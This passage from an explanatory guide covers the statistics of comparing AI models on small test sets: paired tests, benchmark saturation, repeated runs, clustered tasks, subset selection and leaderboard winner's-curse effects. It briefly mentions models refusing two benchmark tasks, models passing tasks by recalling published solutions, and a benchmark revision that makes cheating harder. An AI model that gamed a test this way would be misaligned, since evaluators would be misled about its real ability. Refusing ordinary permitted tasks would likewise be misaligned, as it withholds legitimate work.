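If the models' failures are unrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed, so the first column matches the unpaired formula. The middle column matches the firm's results, since B failed two invoices and A also failed one of them. The firm would need about 306 invoices to confirm a gap of 5 points, and somewhat more with the exact test. That is nearly a third of the 1,000 invoices it handles each month, and its clerks would have to check the record for each invoice tested.

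In real comparisons, pairing often saves more than this. Kotawala took five open models of similar size and compared every two of them on each of four benchmarks, which makes 40 comparisons. The unpaired formula required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one in the median case, and between 1.3 and 5.4 times as many across all 40. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, whose sample-size formula is in fact the paired one above.)

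Kotawala also checked the paired formula against real results. For three pairs of models with gaps of 6 to 10 points, Kotawala drew 1,000 random samples of the recommended size. McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of them, so the formula is accurate enough for planning. However, the formula requires knowing how often the two models disagree, which a buyer can only guess before running a trial.

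In 11 of the 40 comparisons, the benchmark had too few questions to detect a gap of the size observed. Those 11 were all seven gaps of 2 points or less and four of the ten between 2 and 5 points. The benchmarks had enough questions to detect all 23 larger gaps. These benchmarks are far larger than most tests of long tasks.

Pairing can only help so much, because the gap between two models cannot exceed the share of tasks on which they disagree. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of routing decisions in twelve languages, has 322 items, and its top five systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of them, or about 12 items. At the stricter significance level of 0.01 that *PolyRoute* uses, the smallest gap it could reliably detect is also 3.6 points, so one system would have to win nearly every item on which the two disagree. The largest gap among the five is 2.8 points, which is too small to detect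 reliably.

Each language has only about 26 items, and *PolyRoute* sensibly does not rank the systems by language. By the formula, two systems that disagree on a quarter of the items would need a gap of 34 points, but their gap can't exceed 25. The firm's 40 invoices have the same problem, since two systems that disagree on 10% of them would need a gap of about 14 points and can't differ by more than 10.

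A paired comparison requires each model's result on every task, which a table of percentages doesn't provide. Buyers who run their own tests have these results and should keep them. For the 40 invoices, pairing reduces the standard error of the gap from 5.9 points to 4.9, but the interval is still wide, from roughly 5 points in A's favour to 15 points in B's.

### Do high pass rates make differences harder to detect?

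The variance of a pass-or-fail result is largest at a 50% pass rate and shrinks towards either end, so a test becomes less noisy as models approach 100%, although people often say the opposite. A gap of fixed size is therefore easier to detect between two good models than between two that pass about half the tasks. Without pairing, telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560 tasks per model, while telling 90% from 95% takes about 430.

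Two good models are hard to tell apart because the gap between them must be small. If the weaker one passes 98% of tasks, even a perfect model can lead by only 2 points. But a small gap can still matter to the buyer. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of records the clerks have to correct, just as going from 80% to 90% does, but detecting the smaller gap takes about twelve times as many tasks.

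A buyer who wants to know whether one model makes half as many errors as another can judge the size of a test better by the number of failures than by the number of tasks. In the unpaired calculation, the test needs about 39 failures by the weaker model to tell 80% from 90%, 43 to tell 90% from 95%, and 46 to tell 98% from 99%. With the firm's degree of overlap, about 30 failures are enough in each case, but model A failed only four of the firm's invoices.

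Harder tasks can make two models easier to tell apart by widening the gap between their scores. According to Terminal-Bench, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9% on version 2.1, a gap of 4.9 points. On version 3.0, which is harder, they scored 33.8% and 21.1%, a gap of 12.7 points. The variance was higher on version 3.0 because Fable 5's score was closer to 50%, but the number of tasks needed to detect the difference still fell from about 990 to about 190. Those figures assume one run per task, without pairing the two models' results by task, and even 190 is more than the 74 tasks in version 3.0.

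The top scores on the older version were close together. In September 2026, the top five entries on the leaderboard in Harbor's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* scored between 85.8% and 87.4%, a range of less than one and a half tasks out of 89. By the unpaired formula, telling the first from the fifth would take about 7,100 tasks per model.

### Saturated tasks

A saturated task can never be discordant, because every model being compared passes it. Removing such tasks saves money without losing any evidence about which model is better, but it also makes the scores look further apart. If the firm dropped the 35 invoices that both models passed, A would score 20% and B 60%. The gap would grow from 5 points to 40, but the p-value would still be 0.63, because it depends only on the four invoices where the models disagreed. New tasks help only if they produce new disagreements, as those in Terminal-Bench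 3.0 seem to have done. Fable 5 led by about nine tasks on that version, compared with four on version 2.1.

When Terminal-Bench's developers prepared version 4.0, they counted a task as saturated only if even the smaller models of the latest generation solved it every time. Only two of the 74 tasks in version 3.0 met that criterion. A task that the two best models always solve but a small, cheap one sometimes fails would stay in the benchmark, even though it would not help anyone choose between the best two. A buyer with a shortlist should therefore expect to find more tasks that are saturated for those models than the developers removed.

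They removed six more tasks for other reasons. Models refused to do two of them, solutions to another two had become public, and the last two had unresolved faults or didn't run on every platform. These tasks can distort a comparison in ways that saturated tasks can't. For instance, a model that finds or remembers a published solution could pass a task it would otherwise fail.

The developers also gave models more time, memory and processing power. According to Justin Bauer, who reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, models had failed some tasks in version 3.0 that they could have done with more resources. To set the new limits, the developers ran the tasks with far more resources than they expected to need, then chose a level that didn't affect the scores. A time limit can make a slow model look less capable than a fast one, which matters only if the buyer's own work has similar deadlines.

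Scores from versions 3.0 and 4.0 are not comparable after so many changes. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* argues that developers should maintain benchmarks like software, with regular repairs and numbered versions. When the first number changes, as from 3.0 to 4.0, models must attempt the affected tasks again, but when only the second changes, the developers can re-mark the saved work without new runs. Version 4.1, which Snorkel AI announced by mid-November 2026, keeps the 66 tasks but repairs some of the marking programs and makes cheating harder. A buyer who compares two published scores should first check that they come from the same version.

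### How common is saturation?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks. They call a whole benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. They call it stagnated when the top models are indistinguishable at a lower score, because it may still distinguish better models. They found the two hard to tell apart in practice because nobody knows the highest attainable score for most benchmarks.

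The study measured saturation with an index from 0 to 1, which compares the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with that gap's standard error. By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

The number of benchmarks that count as saturated depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues handled benchmark size. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, they replaced the number of tasks with its square root, so a benchmark of 1,000 tasks is treated as if it had about 32. If the top model on such a benchmark scores 90% and the fifth 88%, the index is 0.94, which they class as very high. With all 1,000 tasks in the formula, it would be 0.13, which is low. When they tried the full number of tasks, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The study is therefore better evidence of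 how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues also found less saturation in benchmarks with more tasks. This agrees with the sample-size formula, but it's partly built into their index, which is lower for a larger benchmark with the same scores. Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those released in the past two years, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping the test data private made no visible difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test data.

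*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) uses a simpler rule. It tested 41 models on sorting requests by what the user wants, and counted a benchmark as saturated when more than half the models scored above 80%. On SNIPS, one of the older benchmarks, 32 of the 41 models did. The rule ignores how far apart the scores are. A benchmark with scores spread evenly from 81% to 99% would count as saturated, even though it could separate many of the models.

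### How well do single tasks separate models?

A benchmark can also contain many uninformative tasks even when models don't score high on it. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, gave questions from six benchmarks to six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They collected 20 answers to each question from every model, ranked the models by overall performance, and checked whether the stronger ones did better on each question.

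On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, 62% of the questions showed no overall improvement from the weakest of six models to the strongest. Some were easy for all six or too hard for all of them, and on others the stronger models did no better than the weaker ones. Such questions make the benchmark larger but do little to rank these models correctly.

On some questions, a weaker model did better than a stronger one by more than chance would readily explain. Hu and colleagues flagged 56% of the questions in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, for this reason, but only 8% of those in MATH, a set of mathematics problems. They inspected some of the flagged questions and found faults in the content or the marking. A flag doesn't prove a question is faulty, since a model that is weaker overall may still be better at some things. The rate also depends on which models are compared. For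 GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 4% with one family of models and 28% with a mixed group.

*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 benchmarks on how far apart they place 11 models. The score rises with the spread of the results and with the share of model pairs that differ by more than 2 points. AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for schools, scored 0.74. MATH-500, on which the models did much better than on AIME, scored 0.16, and ARC, a set of science questions, scored 0.11.

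These scores do not show which benchmark would rank two models most reliably, because the formula leaves out the number of tasks. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth more than 3 points, and two equally good models would count as clearly separated if one got a single extra answer right by luck. AIME may well be better at distinguishing a weak model from a strong one, but 30 problems are too few to reliably show a small difference between two strong models.

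The more tasks the weaker model wins, the more tasks a test needs to detect the same lead, whether those wins reflect real strengths or faulty marking. Suppose the firm's test had two more discordant invoices in every 40, one in favour of each model. B's lead would still be 5 points, but the share of discordant invoices would rise from 10% to 15%, and detecting the lead would take about 463 invoices instead of 306.

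## Can repeated runs or a well-chosen subset make up for having few tasks?

The firm needs about 306 invoices to confirm a gap of 5 points between A and B, and a clerk has to check the record for each one. Running a model costs much less than a clerk's time, so the firm might keep its 40 invoices and run each model ten times on every one. That would give it 400 results per model without any extra checking. The value of the extra results depends on why the models fail.

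### Chance in the tasks and chance in the runs

Suppose that A's true pass rate is 90%. At one extreme, A always fails the 10% of invoices that have handwritten amounts and always passes the rest. Ten runs on the same 40 invoices would give the same score every time, but that score could still be a poor guide to next month's work, because the clerks may have picked two handwritten invoices or seven by chance. At the other extreme, all invoices are equally hard and A has a 90% chance of passing any of them on any run, so another run on the same invoice is as informative as a run on a new one.

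Most models fall somewhere in between. If *x* is the model's chance of passing a particular task, the variance of a single result splits into two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \text{Var}(x) + \text{E}[x(1-x)]$$

Var(*x*) measures how much the model's chance of passing differs from task to task. E[*x*(1 − *x*)] measures how inconsistent the model is when it repeats the same task. With *K* runs on each of *n* tasks, the variance of the pass rate is

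$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\text{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right)$$

Adding tasks shrinks both parts of the variance, but adding runs shrinks only the part that comes from the model's inconsistency between runs. In Miller's example, a model's chances of passing are spread evenly across tasks from 0% to 100%. Running each task twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

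The table shows how many tasks, run once each, would give the same precision as 40 tasks run several times.

| Share of variance from run-to-run chance | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 46 | 50 | 52 | 53 |
| 50% | 53 | 67 | 73 | 80 |
| 75% | 64 | 100 | 123 | 160 |
| 90% | 73 | 143 | 211 | 400 |

Running every task twice is enough to estimate this share roughly. Two runs of the same task disagree with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*), so half the disagreement rate estimates the run-to-run variance. If A's two runs disagreed on four of the 40 invoices, that variance would be 0.05. The total variance at a 90% pass rate is 0.09, so slightly more than half would come from run-to-run variation.

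The more obvious method, comparing the total scores of several runs, wastes most of the information. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, simulated a test of 100 tasks with five runs each. Estimates based on the five totals had about 500 times the variance of estimates based on the individual tasks.

For a fixed number of runs, new tasks are never worse than repeats and usually better. Repeats are worthwhile because a checked task often costs more than a run. If preparing a task costs *c*<sub>task</sub> and running it once costs *c*<sub>run</sub>, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to run each task about

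$$K = \sqrt{\frac{\text{E}[x(1-x)]}{\text{Var}(x)} \times \frac{c_{\text{task}}}{c_{\text{run}}}}$$

times. Suppose that checking an invoice costs the firm $1.50, a run costs 5 cents, and the two parts of the variance are equal. The formula gives 5.5, so the firm should run each invoice five or six times before it pays for more invoices.

### Repeats help more in a comparison

Comparing two models on the same tasks cancels much of the effect of task difficulty, but the random variation between each model's runs remains. Averaging over repeated runs reduces that variation, so repeats usually help a paired comparison more than an estimate of one model's pass rate.

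In Miller's example with 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once, for both models, lowers the smallest gap that the test can detect 80% of the time from 12.9 points to 6.8. That is the precision of about 707 questions run once. Even unlimited runs would not bring the gap below 5.7 points. Miller reports a drop from 13.2 points to 7.5 because the calculation uses a variance of 1/9 instead of the correct 1/12, the same mistake as in the recommendation of 1,000 questions.

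In paired comparisons of real models on many benchmarks, Wang found that chance variation between runs was usually larger than chance variation from the choice of problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half the standard error from the runs. For HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that without pairing, two models scoring about 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

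Wang also found that, with one run per task, the standard error of the gap between two models is roughly the standard error of one model's own score. The firm's results fit this rule of thumb well, with a standard error of 4.9 points for the gap and 4.7 for A's pass rate. Someone who has only published percentages can use the rule to judge a gap. If two models score about 65% on 66 tasks with one run each, the standard error of the gap would be about 6 points.

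These findings come from models with fairly similar scores, and repeats help most when comparing closely related models, such as two versions trained from the same starting point. Models from different makers may differ more consistently in which tasks they can do, so repeats may help less. If run-to-run chance makes up three-quarters of the variance in the gap between A and B, ten runs per invoice would lower the number of invoices needed from 306 to about 100. If it makes up a quarter, the firm would still need about 237.

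*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% of the variance in its results to repeated runs, which seems to contradict Wang. But that figure measures how much whole runs differ from one another. Chance on single questions largely evens out over a run, so it would fall into the quarter of the variance that the analysis leaves unexplained.

Repeated runs also make it easy to overstate the evidence. Suppose A and B each repeat their first-run results in the other nine runs. The firm now has 40 discordant results, 30 won by B and 10 by A. A sign test that treats them as 40 separate tasks gives a p-value of 0.002, but they all come from the same four invoices, so the correct p-value is still 0.625. The firm can avoid this mistake by averaging each model's runs on each invoice, taking the difference between the two averages, and calculating the standard error from the 40 differences, one per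 invoice.

### How far do scores move between runs?

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real software projects. In each task, a model has to fix a reported fault so that the project's tests pass. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models on it, each in two harnesses and at two settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 runs.

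The highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% in one harness. A team that tested it only once could have published either figure. The standard deviation of the scores was typically 1.5 points, even with 500 tasks. With 40 tasks of the same kind, it would be about 5.3 points.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that it takes about nine runs of each system to detect an improvement of 2 points, and 36 runs to detect 1 point. These figures apply only to the benchmark's 500 tasks, because the calculation leaves out chance in the choice of tasks. Their results also allow a rough estimate of how much repeated runs would reduce the error in measuring generalized accuracy. For the model DeepSWE-preview, which passed 34.4% of tasks in one harness, run-to-run chance made up about half of the variance.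 Ten runs instead of one would reduce its standard error from 2.1 points to 1.6. For Devstral-2, which passed 63.5% in the other harness, run-to-run chance made up only about a quarter of the variance, so ten runs would reduce the standard error less, from 2.2 points to 1.9.

Runs still vary when the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, is set to 0. Bjarnason and colleagues found about as much variation at temperature 0 as at the usual settings, even though the model should then always choose the most likely next word and every run should be identical. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how they group requests, and this is occasionally enough to change a word.

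A single changed word can affect the rest of a run, including whether the model passes. In two runs at temperature 0 on a fault in the web framework Django, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 *tokens* (words or parts of words), then slightly different wording. In one run it went on to search a single file and put its correction in the wrong place. In the other it searched the whole folder, found the right place and passed.

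Lowering the temperature can also change how well the model performs. DeepSWE-preview's score in one harness fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, while Devstral-2's barely changed.

Even if temperature 0 did make a model perfectly consistent, it might only replace run-to-run chance with more chance from the choice of questions. Miller imagines a set of true-or-false questions on which a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so it always passes the questions on which it had a better than even chance and always fails the others. The total variance of a single result stays the same, but all of it now comes from the choice of questions, so repeated runs can't reduce it. Wang found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code. The total variance was about the same at temperatures of 0.8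 and 0.2, but most of it came from run-to-run chance at 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2. A buyer should test each model at the temperature they plan to use.

### What NIST's statistical models add

Two tests with the same average score can differ in how much they would gain from repeated runs. Keller and colleagues examined this in their report for NIST by fitting *generalized linear mixed models* to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. This type of statistical model estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty, then uses both to predict the chance of a pass. It treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population, so it can estimate generalized accuracy directly.

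The language models averaged roughly 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. "Penguins in a Table" has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies" has questions about whether arguments are logically valid. NIST reports that the models were more consistent across runs of the same question on the table problems than on the logic questions, but that their performance varied more from one table problem to the next. Extra runs would therefore help a tester more on the logic questions, while the table test needs more questions.

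The mixed models gave much the same accuracy estimates as ordinary averages, with narrower confidence intervals. They require more assumptions about the data, some of which a tester can check. They also estimated the difficulty of each question, and these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels assigned by GPQA-Diamond's question writers. A buyer should therefore be wary of guessing which tasks will be hard for a model. With only two models and 40 invoices, the firm would be relying heavily on the mixed models' assumptions, so simple averages are safer.

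### Tasks that share a source

A test can also be smaller than it looks because its tasks resemble one another. If five suppliers each sent eight of the 40 invoices, a model that misreads one supplier's layout may fail all eight from that supplier. Statisticians call such tasks *clustered*.

They measure the resemblance with the *intraclass correlation*, *ρ*. It is 0 if two tasks from the same source are no more alike in their results than any other two, and 1 if a model always passes or fails a source's tasks together. Suppose that each source supplies *m* tasks and each result has a variance of *σ*². The variance of the number of passes from one source is

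$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

For independent tasks it would be *mσ*². The factor in brackets, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, is the *design effect*, and dividing the number of tasks by it gives the equivalent number of independent tasks. With eight invoices from each of five suppliers and a *ρ* of 0.3, the design effect is 3.1, so the 40 invoices are equivalent to about 13 independent ones. Adding invoices from the same suppliers hardly helps. A total of 200, with 40 from each supplier, would be equivalent to about 16, and no number of invoices from these suppliers would be equivalent to more than 17.

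This is a serious problem on some well-known benchmarks. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled Miller's estimate of the standard error of a real model's score, so the score was only about as precise as one from 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which asks the same 250 school mathematics questions in ten languages, the same kind of adjustment nearly doubled the standard error.

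*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how clustering affects scores on GSM-Symbolic. This benchmark was built by turning school mathematics questions into templates and generating many problems from each by changing details such as names and numbers. Qiu had one small mathematics model attempt the problems, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from different numbers of templates. To measure coverage, Qiu used the score on the whole collection of problems as the true value.

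| How the 100 problems were drawn | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 templates, 2 each | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 each | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 each | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary interval was about equally wide in every row, because the usual formula doesn't account for where the problems came from. Repeats didn't solve this either. Every score in the table already averages 16 attempts at each problem, and the standard deviation with ten templates was still 9.2 points.

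The estimated *ρ* was very high, about 0.74, because problems from the same template are nearly identical. Software tasks from the same project have much less in common. Qiu found a typical *ρ* of about 0.03 across 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 code repositories. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark, so they were only about as precise as 26 random tasks.

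Forty tasks spread over eight repositories did slightly better than 40 random ones. Only ten repositories had enough tasks for that comparison, so drawing eight of them left little to chance. Likewise, if the firm buys from only five suppliers and expects no others, a test that includes all five in their usual proportions has no chance variation from the choice of suppliers. The design effect of 3.1 applies if the five are a sample of many suppliers, or if the firm expects new ones.

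The simplest correction is to multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For ten templates the multiplier is about 2.8, and it raised coverage from about half to more than 90%. But this correction requires *ρ*, which is hard to estimate. A common alternative is to resample whole sources from the test itself, but the resulting intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% with two repositories. With one repository they never contained it, because a single source can't show how sources differ.

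Qiu therefore recommends estimating *ρ* from other data. For SWE-bench Verified, the published results of three earlier systems were typically enough to predict the effect of clustering on a new one. Qiu estimates that a firm without such results would need several tasks from each of at least 15 sources to estimate *ρ*. The value of *ρ* can also differ between models. Spreading a small test over as many suppliers as possible is easier than correcting for clustering afterwards. Qiu studied the scores of single systems, and the effect of clustering on a paired comparison may be smaller if both models struggle with the same suppliers.

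### When the harness matters more than the tasks

A benchmark that uses only one or two harnesses has a similar problem, since a harness may suit some models better than others. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models as agents in different harnesses. They calculated how reliably each benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means chance has no effect on the ranking.

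Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking particular combinations of model and harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the models themselves across harnesses. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by no more than 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark that already has 300 tasks, it would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153. Extra tasks help so little because running them in the same harness doesn't remove any advantage that harness gives a model. These estimates are very uncertain, though, because each benchmark used only two or three harnesses.

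Buyers who test models in the harness they will use largely avoid this problem, because they are choosing a combination of model and harness anyway. Hardy and colleagues also found that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from 0.44 to 0.75. This matters much more to a company that wants one model for many kinds of work than to a firm that only processes invoices.

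### A few tasks to stand for many

Researchers have also tried to make small tests more informative by choosing the tasks carefully. Their methods start with a large benchmark and the results of many earlier models on every task in it. If the same models tend to pass and fail two tasks, running both is partly redundant. A program can sort the tasks into groups with similar results and pick one from each. Some methods also give a task more weight if it represents a larger group.

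Later methods for choosing a subset follow two from 2024. Anchor Points groups tasks by how confident earlier models were in the correct answers. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) first estimates each task's characteristics, such as difficulty, using *item response theory*, a technique from school testing. The paper reported that 100 chosen questions were enough to accurately estimate a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of about 14,000 questions.

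An accurate estimate of one model's score may still not be precise enough to rank two similar models. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) tested whether small subsets rank pairs of models in the same order as the full benchmark. They used published results from several hundred models on four benchmarks. In the main experiments, they used 300 models to select the tasks and the rest to test the selection. The subsets ranged from 10 to 1,000 tasks, and they repeated each experiment 50 times with different random splits of the models and tasks.

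Their measure, the *minimum detectable ability difference*, is the smallest gap between two models' scores on the full benchmark at which a subset ranks them correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten tasks, the best method, Anchor Points, needed a gap of 3 points on MMLU, 3.5 on its harder successor MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard and 6.5 on GPQA. On MMLU, ten tasks chosen by tinyBenchmarks needed a gap of 12.5 points, and ten random tasks needed 20.

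The advantage of careful selection disappeared as the subsets grew. At about 250 tasks, random samples were competitive with the other methods, and every method could rank models whose scores differed by 2 points. With 1,000 tasks, Anchor Points was the worst method, probably because its groups had become very uneven. Nearly half of the groups contained a single task, and the largest 10% of groups contained half the benchmark.

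Buyers usually compare models of similar quality, which are the hardest to rank. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 models of the same size on MMLU-Pro. With 25 tasks, every method of choosing the tasks needed a gap of at least 5 points to rank two models reliably, but 51% of the pairs differed by 5 points or less. With 1,000 tasks, most methods needed a gap of only 2 points, but 21% of the pairs were still too close to rank reliably.

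A test also needs far fewer tasks to rank two models correctly 80% of the time than to detect a statistically significant difference 80% of the time. The first requires a true gap of about 0.84 standard errors and the second about 2.8, so for the same gap the second takes roughly 11 times as many tasks. Suppose that in the firm's test B's true pass rate is 95% and A's is 90%, with the same overlap as before. A new test of 40 invoices would put B ahead 78% of the time and A ahead 9% of the time, and would otherwise end in a tie. The result would be significant only about 3% of the time. A small test can therefore favour the better model fairly often without giving the firm good evidence that the model is better.

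Later work has improved the predictions, but its gains depend on new models resembling old ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Most did worse than simply taking a random sample of tasks and using earlier models' results to predict the rest by regression. All the methods became much less accurate for models stronger than those they had learned from, and few then beat the plain average of a random sample. A new method introduced in the paper consistently beat that average, but usually by a modest amount. The loss of accuracy on stronger models is a serious weakness for buyers, who often consider a model because it is newer and better than earlier ones.

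Another approach is to choose tasks that separate models well. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) describes a method that mostly picks questions of medium difficulty, whereas earlier methods pick a broader range. But difficulty for earlier models can be a poor guide to difficulty for a new one, which may pass all the medium-difficulty questions.

Reduced benchmarks can work well when they remain large overall. Tateno (2026), in *HAKARI-Bench*, shrank 551 datasets that test search systems and evaluated 55 models on them. The reduced benchmark ranked models in almost the same overall order as three established benchmarks on the models and datasets they shared, with rank correlations above 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). Each dataset is small, but a model's overall rank depends on hundreds of them. A high correlation across many models is weak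 evidence that the benchmark orders two close models correctly, and Tateno recommends it for quick selection rather than as a replacement for a full evaluation.

Subset methods reduce the cost of running a large benchmark, but the firm doesn't have a large benchmark. It has 40 checked invoices and no record of how earlier models did on them. If it had 1,000, it could run both models on all of them for about $100 at 5 cents a run, and would have no reason to pick a subset.

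## What can be read from the order of a leaderboard?

The firm is comparing two models, but a leaderboard may rank dozens, and a buyer tends to look first at the top one. That model's score is usually too high, because it reached first place partly through luck, which doesn't carry over to new tasks.

### The best of ten equal models

Suppose that ten models each have a true pass rate of 90%, and the firm tests all of them on 40 invoices. Each model passes 36 on average, but some do better by chance, and the ranking puts the luckiest first. Let *F*(*k*) be the chance that a single model passes *k* invoices or fewer. If the models' results are unrelated, the chance that all ten pass *k* or fewer is *F*(*k*)¹⁰, and the best model's average number of passes is

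$$40-\sum_{k=0}^{39}F(k)^{10}\approx 38.6$$

That is a score of 96.6%. A single model of this quality passes 38 or more invoices 22% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.777¹⁰, or about 92%.

| Equal models tested (true rate 90%) | Average top score on 40 tasks | Chance that the top score is 38 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 22% |
| 2 | 92.6% | 40% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 72% |
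| 10 | 96.6% | 92% |
| 20 | 97.7% | 99% |
| 50 | 98.8% | over 99.9% |

B passed 38 of the firm's invoices. That would be an ordinary score for the best of ten candidates, even if all ten had a true pass rate of 90%. On a new set of invoices, the winner would average only 90%. Statisticians call this drop the *winner's curse*.

The table somewhat overstates the inflation for real models, which tend to fail the same hard tasks, so some of the luck in which tasks were chosen affects all their scores alike. If the scores of any two models have a correlation of *ρ*, the inflation is multiplied by about √(1 − *ρ*), so a correlation of 0.5 removes roughly 30% of it. Real differences in ability also reduce the inflation, because a model that is far ahead would come first without luck. The inflation is largest when many closely matched models are tested on a few tasks.

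In *SOTA or Luck?* (SOTA means "state of the art"), Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the inflation on 14 real benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, they drew 5,000 random sets of 268 tasks from its 500, allowing repeats, and ranked all 173 entries on each set. They then compared the winning entry's score on each set with its score on the whole benchmark. The average excess, scaled down because the sets are smaller than the benchmark, is the estimated inflation. It was 0.9 points for the two tied leaders, which lowers their score from 79.2% to 78.3%. Seven of the 13 rises in this benchmark's top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

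Two of the 14 benchmarks have only 50 tasks each, and they had the largest corrections. The correction lowered the top score from 86.8% to 82.9% on LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, and from 69.0% to 65.9% on Tau2 Airline, a customer service test. Halving this inflation takes about four times as many tasks, just as halving a standard error does.

To check their method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random, chose the winner on one half and scored it again on the other. The gap between the two scores averaged 2.4 points, and the correction reduced it to 0.7. The correction works less well for any single winner. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, it lowered the typical error of the winning score only from 2.0 points to 1.6. A buyer can avoid the problem more directly by retesting the winner on tasks not used to choose it.

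### Winners among hidden candidates

A leaderboard may not show how many versions of a model were tested. On Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site calculates ratings from the votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers were testing many unreleased versions of a model there and publishing only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

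Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much their scores would differ by chance. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several members of the team work for Cohere, which makes these models and competes on the leaderboard.

They also simulated the practice and reported that testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. The paper's summary gives a different figure for the simulation, about 100 points from ten versions.

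LMArena, which operates the site, disputed the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions vary, and that the researchers had chosen this variation arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said this gain fades as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals.

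*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, adds that the simulation mixes real differences between versions with luck. A developer who picks a version that really is better gives its customers a better model, so only the part of the score that comes from luck is misleading. This distinction is sound, and it makes the 50-point figure a poor estimate of the bias. The overlapping intervals are a weaker reply, because they mean luck can easily put one copy several places above the other.

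New votes reduce the part of a score that came from luck. If the site pools all its votes, adding 3,000 new ones to the first 3,000 would remove about half the inflation. The site, now called Arena, still allows developers to test several versions, but it marks a score as preliminary until enough votes have arrived after the release, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Arena also requires developers to confirm in writing that they will release the version they tested (Arena, 2026). A benchmark with fixed tasks gets no new votes, so a lucky score stays on the leaderboard until someone reruns the model or changes the tasks.

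Versions of the same model also resemble each other, which limits how much a developer can gain by trying many. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated how large a lead must be to remain convincing if the leading model was the best of 27 hidden versions. The required lead was the same as for 5 to 19 unrelated versions, depending on how similar the 27 were. Outsiders don't know how many versions a company tried or how similar they were, so they can't correct a published score with any confidence.

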